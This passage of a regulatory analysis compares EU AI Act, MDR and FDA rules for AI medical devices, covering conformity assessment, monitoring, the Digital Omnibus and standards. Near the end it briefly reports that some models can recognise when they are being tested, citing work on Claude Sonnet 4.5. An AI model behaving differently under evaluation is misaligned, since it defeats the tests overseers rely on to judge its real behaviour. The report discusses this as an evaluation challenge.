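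In a conformity assessment, a provider demonstrates that a system meets these requirements. Under Article 43, a medical device goes through the procedure that the MDR prescribes for its class, and the notified body also considers the AI Act's requirements. MDCG notes that manufacturers can put all the information into a single set of documents, and encourages them to combine their testing and reporting as well.

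Under Annex VII, the notified body can ask for further evidence or tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's are not satisfactory. It can obtain access to the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary and other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. Testing before inspecting the model's internals is sensible for a model like classifier C, because a few dozen labelled images from another scanner would make its failure obvious.

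Under the MDR, notified bodies may review documentation for a sample of devices in classes IIa (low to medium risk) and IIb (medium to high risk), rather than for every device before it goes on sale. According to MDCG, they must assess at least one representative device for each category in class IIa and each generic group in class IIb before issuing a certificate. The same sampling rules apply to high-risk AI. A company with two X-ray programs in one category might therefore have only one set of test results reviewed in advance. This review would provide weak assurance about the other program, since D'Amour and colleagues found differences even between models trained with the same code and data.

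### Clinical evaluation under the Medical Device Regulation

The AI Act leaves the MDR's requirement for a clinical evaluation in place. In this evaluation, a manufacturer collects and assesses clinical data to show that its device is safe, performs as intended and benefits patients. The manufacturer must keep the evaluation up to date while the device is on sale.

Earlier MDCG guidance on software, from 2020, divides the evidence into three parts. Manufacturers have to establish:

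- a valid clinical association, meaning that the software's output is related to the patient's condition
- technical performance, meaning that the software reliably and accurately produces the intended output from its inputs
- clinical performance, meaning that the output is clinically relevant for the intended patients.

An explanation could help with the first part. If it shows that a model relies on a particular type of lesion, the manufacturer can cite medical research linking that lesion to the disease. Like the tracking premise, this argument depends on medical knowledge. The manufacturer would still need tests to establish technical and clinical performance.

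The two laws overlap, but the MDR is more concerned with benefit to patients, while the AI Act has more detailed rules on training data, automatic logs, human oversight and robustness. Software could detect a disease accurately without improving anyone's care, for instance if doctors would have found it anyway. It could also benefit the patients in a clinical study even though its developers had not adequately checked its training data for bias.

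MDCG says the data should adequately represent the intended patients, the environment of use and the measurement inputs, so that manufacturers can reasonably generalise the results. It lists patient characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity, location and medical condition. The aims include managing "dataset drift" and finding groups for whom the model may underperform, including over time. This guidance addresses distribution shift more explicitly than Article 15. MDCG suggests no minimum number of hospitals, whereas the FDA suggests at least three sites in its draft guidance.

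### Monitoring and changes after sale

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Hospitals must also monitor the systems they use and inform the provider where relevant. The MDR already requires manufacturers to monitor devices after sale, so MDCG expects the main change to be that providers must also check, where relevant, for interactions with other AI systems and devices.

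A shift in SHAP scores could be a warning sign in this monitoring, but the provider would still need confirmed diagnoses to check whether the system met the Act's accuracy requirement.

Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The term covers unplanned changes that affect a system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, the provider can specify changes in advance, and those the notified body has already assessed do not count as substantial modifications. The FDA's change control plans are similar.

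The law treats a change in the system's surroundings differently. If a hospital replaces its scanners and the software stays the same, nobody has modified the AI system, even if its accuracy falls sharply. Monitoring is then the main legal protection for patients. Unless the provider's instructions cover such a change, the hospital has to notice that something is wrong.

### Whether medical devices will stay under the Act

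Taylor Wessing, a law firm, reports that the European Parliament proposed using the Omnibus to move the medical device regulations from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. This would have removed medical devices from most of these rules, because the Act's high-risk requirements apply to Section B products only through the law for each type of product. The final text moved only machinery, so AI medical devices remain subject to both the Act and the MDR.

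Manufacturers had lobbied for the move. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, the industry association MedTech Europe gives the example of software that detects cancer in tissue samples. It argues that the software's developer already has to demonstrate clinical validity and manage safety under the MDR, so a separate assessment of the AI would duplicate that work without making patients safer.

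The argument is convincing for clinical testing but less so for the other requirements. MDCG points out that the device regulations do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. The Act already allows a single assessment procedure and a single set of documents, which removes some of the duplication.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) includes a compromise in the new Article 2(13). The Commission can limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where the law for a type of product provides equivalent or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. Its stated purpose is to avoid duplication while preserving the Act's level of protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this will affect. It could therefore narrow the transparency duty for medical devices before that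 duty has applied to them.

A separate reform of device law, which the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025, may go further. Arnold & Porter's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) explains that the reform would add AI-specific requirements to the device rules and make those rules the main law for medical AI. MedTech Europe now sees the reform as the critical way to address the concerns that the Omnibus left unresolved.

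The reform is not yet law. In June 2026 member state governments were still examining it and, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*, would probably need to do more work before agreeing a position. The Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. On the same day TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in independent checks, as manufacturers do in simpler rules.

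If the Act stops applying directly to medical devices, the details of the replacement rules will matter more than which law contains them. Requirements for test criteria set in advance, representative data and monitoring would protect patients equally well in either law, but a general statement that devices must be transparent would be a poor substitute.

### Missing technical standards

The Act leaves it to technical standards to define terms such as "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently transparent". A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Standards could specify how to measure robustness to a change of equipment, or what information a hospital needs to interpret an output.

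According to the law firm Cooley, the duties for stand-alone systems were postponed mainly because key standards were not ready in time, which left companies unsure how to demonstrate compliance. A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, has been working on these standards, including one on data and bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also requires the Commission to request unified standards covering both the AI Act and the relevant product law. A manufacturer of AI medical devices could then follow one set of standards for both.

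The new dates apply whether or not the standards are finished. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission had proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, or at a final deadline if it had not confirmed this by then. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Manufacturers now have more certainty about when the duties begin, but they may still have to decide for themselves what some of the requirements mean.

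### General-purpose models

Separate rules already apply to general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

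Providers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its examples of evaluation methods include question sets, practical tasks, simulations and attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. The code also asks for external validity, meaning that test results should be a reasonable guide to how a model will behave outside the test. This is particularly hard to establish for models that can recognise tests.

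The code does not require developers to explain how a model works internally. It mentions more transparent written reasoning as an example of an emerging safeguard, not a standard form of evidence. Developers can still use research on a model's internals to check the external validity of an evaluation, as Anthropic did when it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test.

### The US and European rules compared

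Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, European law will have broader binding requirements for transparency and monitoring than US law. The FDA's draft guidance gives more specific advice on designing a performance test, but manufacturers do not have to follow it. Under both systems, a post hoc explanation generally cannot replace evidence of performance.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
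| Who reviews the device | The FDA | A notified body for most AI devices, sometimes by sampling; the manufacturer for some low-risk ones |
| Evidence before sale | Usually substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, supported by performance data where needed; reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for the riskiest devices | Clinical evaluation under the MDR; for high-risk AI, also tests against preset metrics from August 2028 |
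| Role of transparency | Mainly recommended information for users; the ability to review the basis for advice can exempt some decision-support software from device rules | A binding design requirement for high-risk AI from August 2028, with disagreement about whether it includes explainability |
| Provision for shift after sale | The FDA encourages performance monitoring but requires it only for some devices; manufacturers can get planned updates authorised in advance | The MDR already requires monitoring, and the AI Act will add to it; notified bodies can assess some planned changes in advance |
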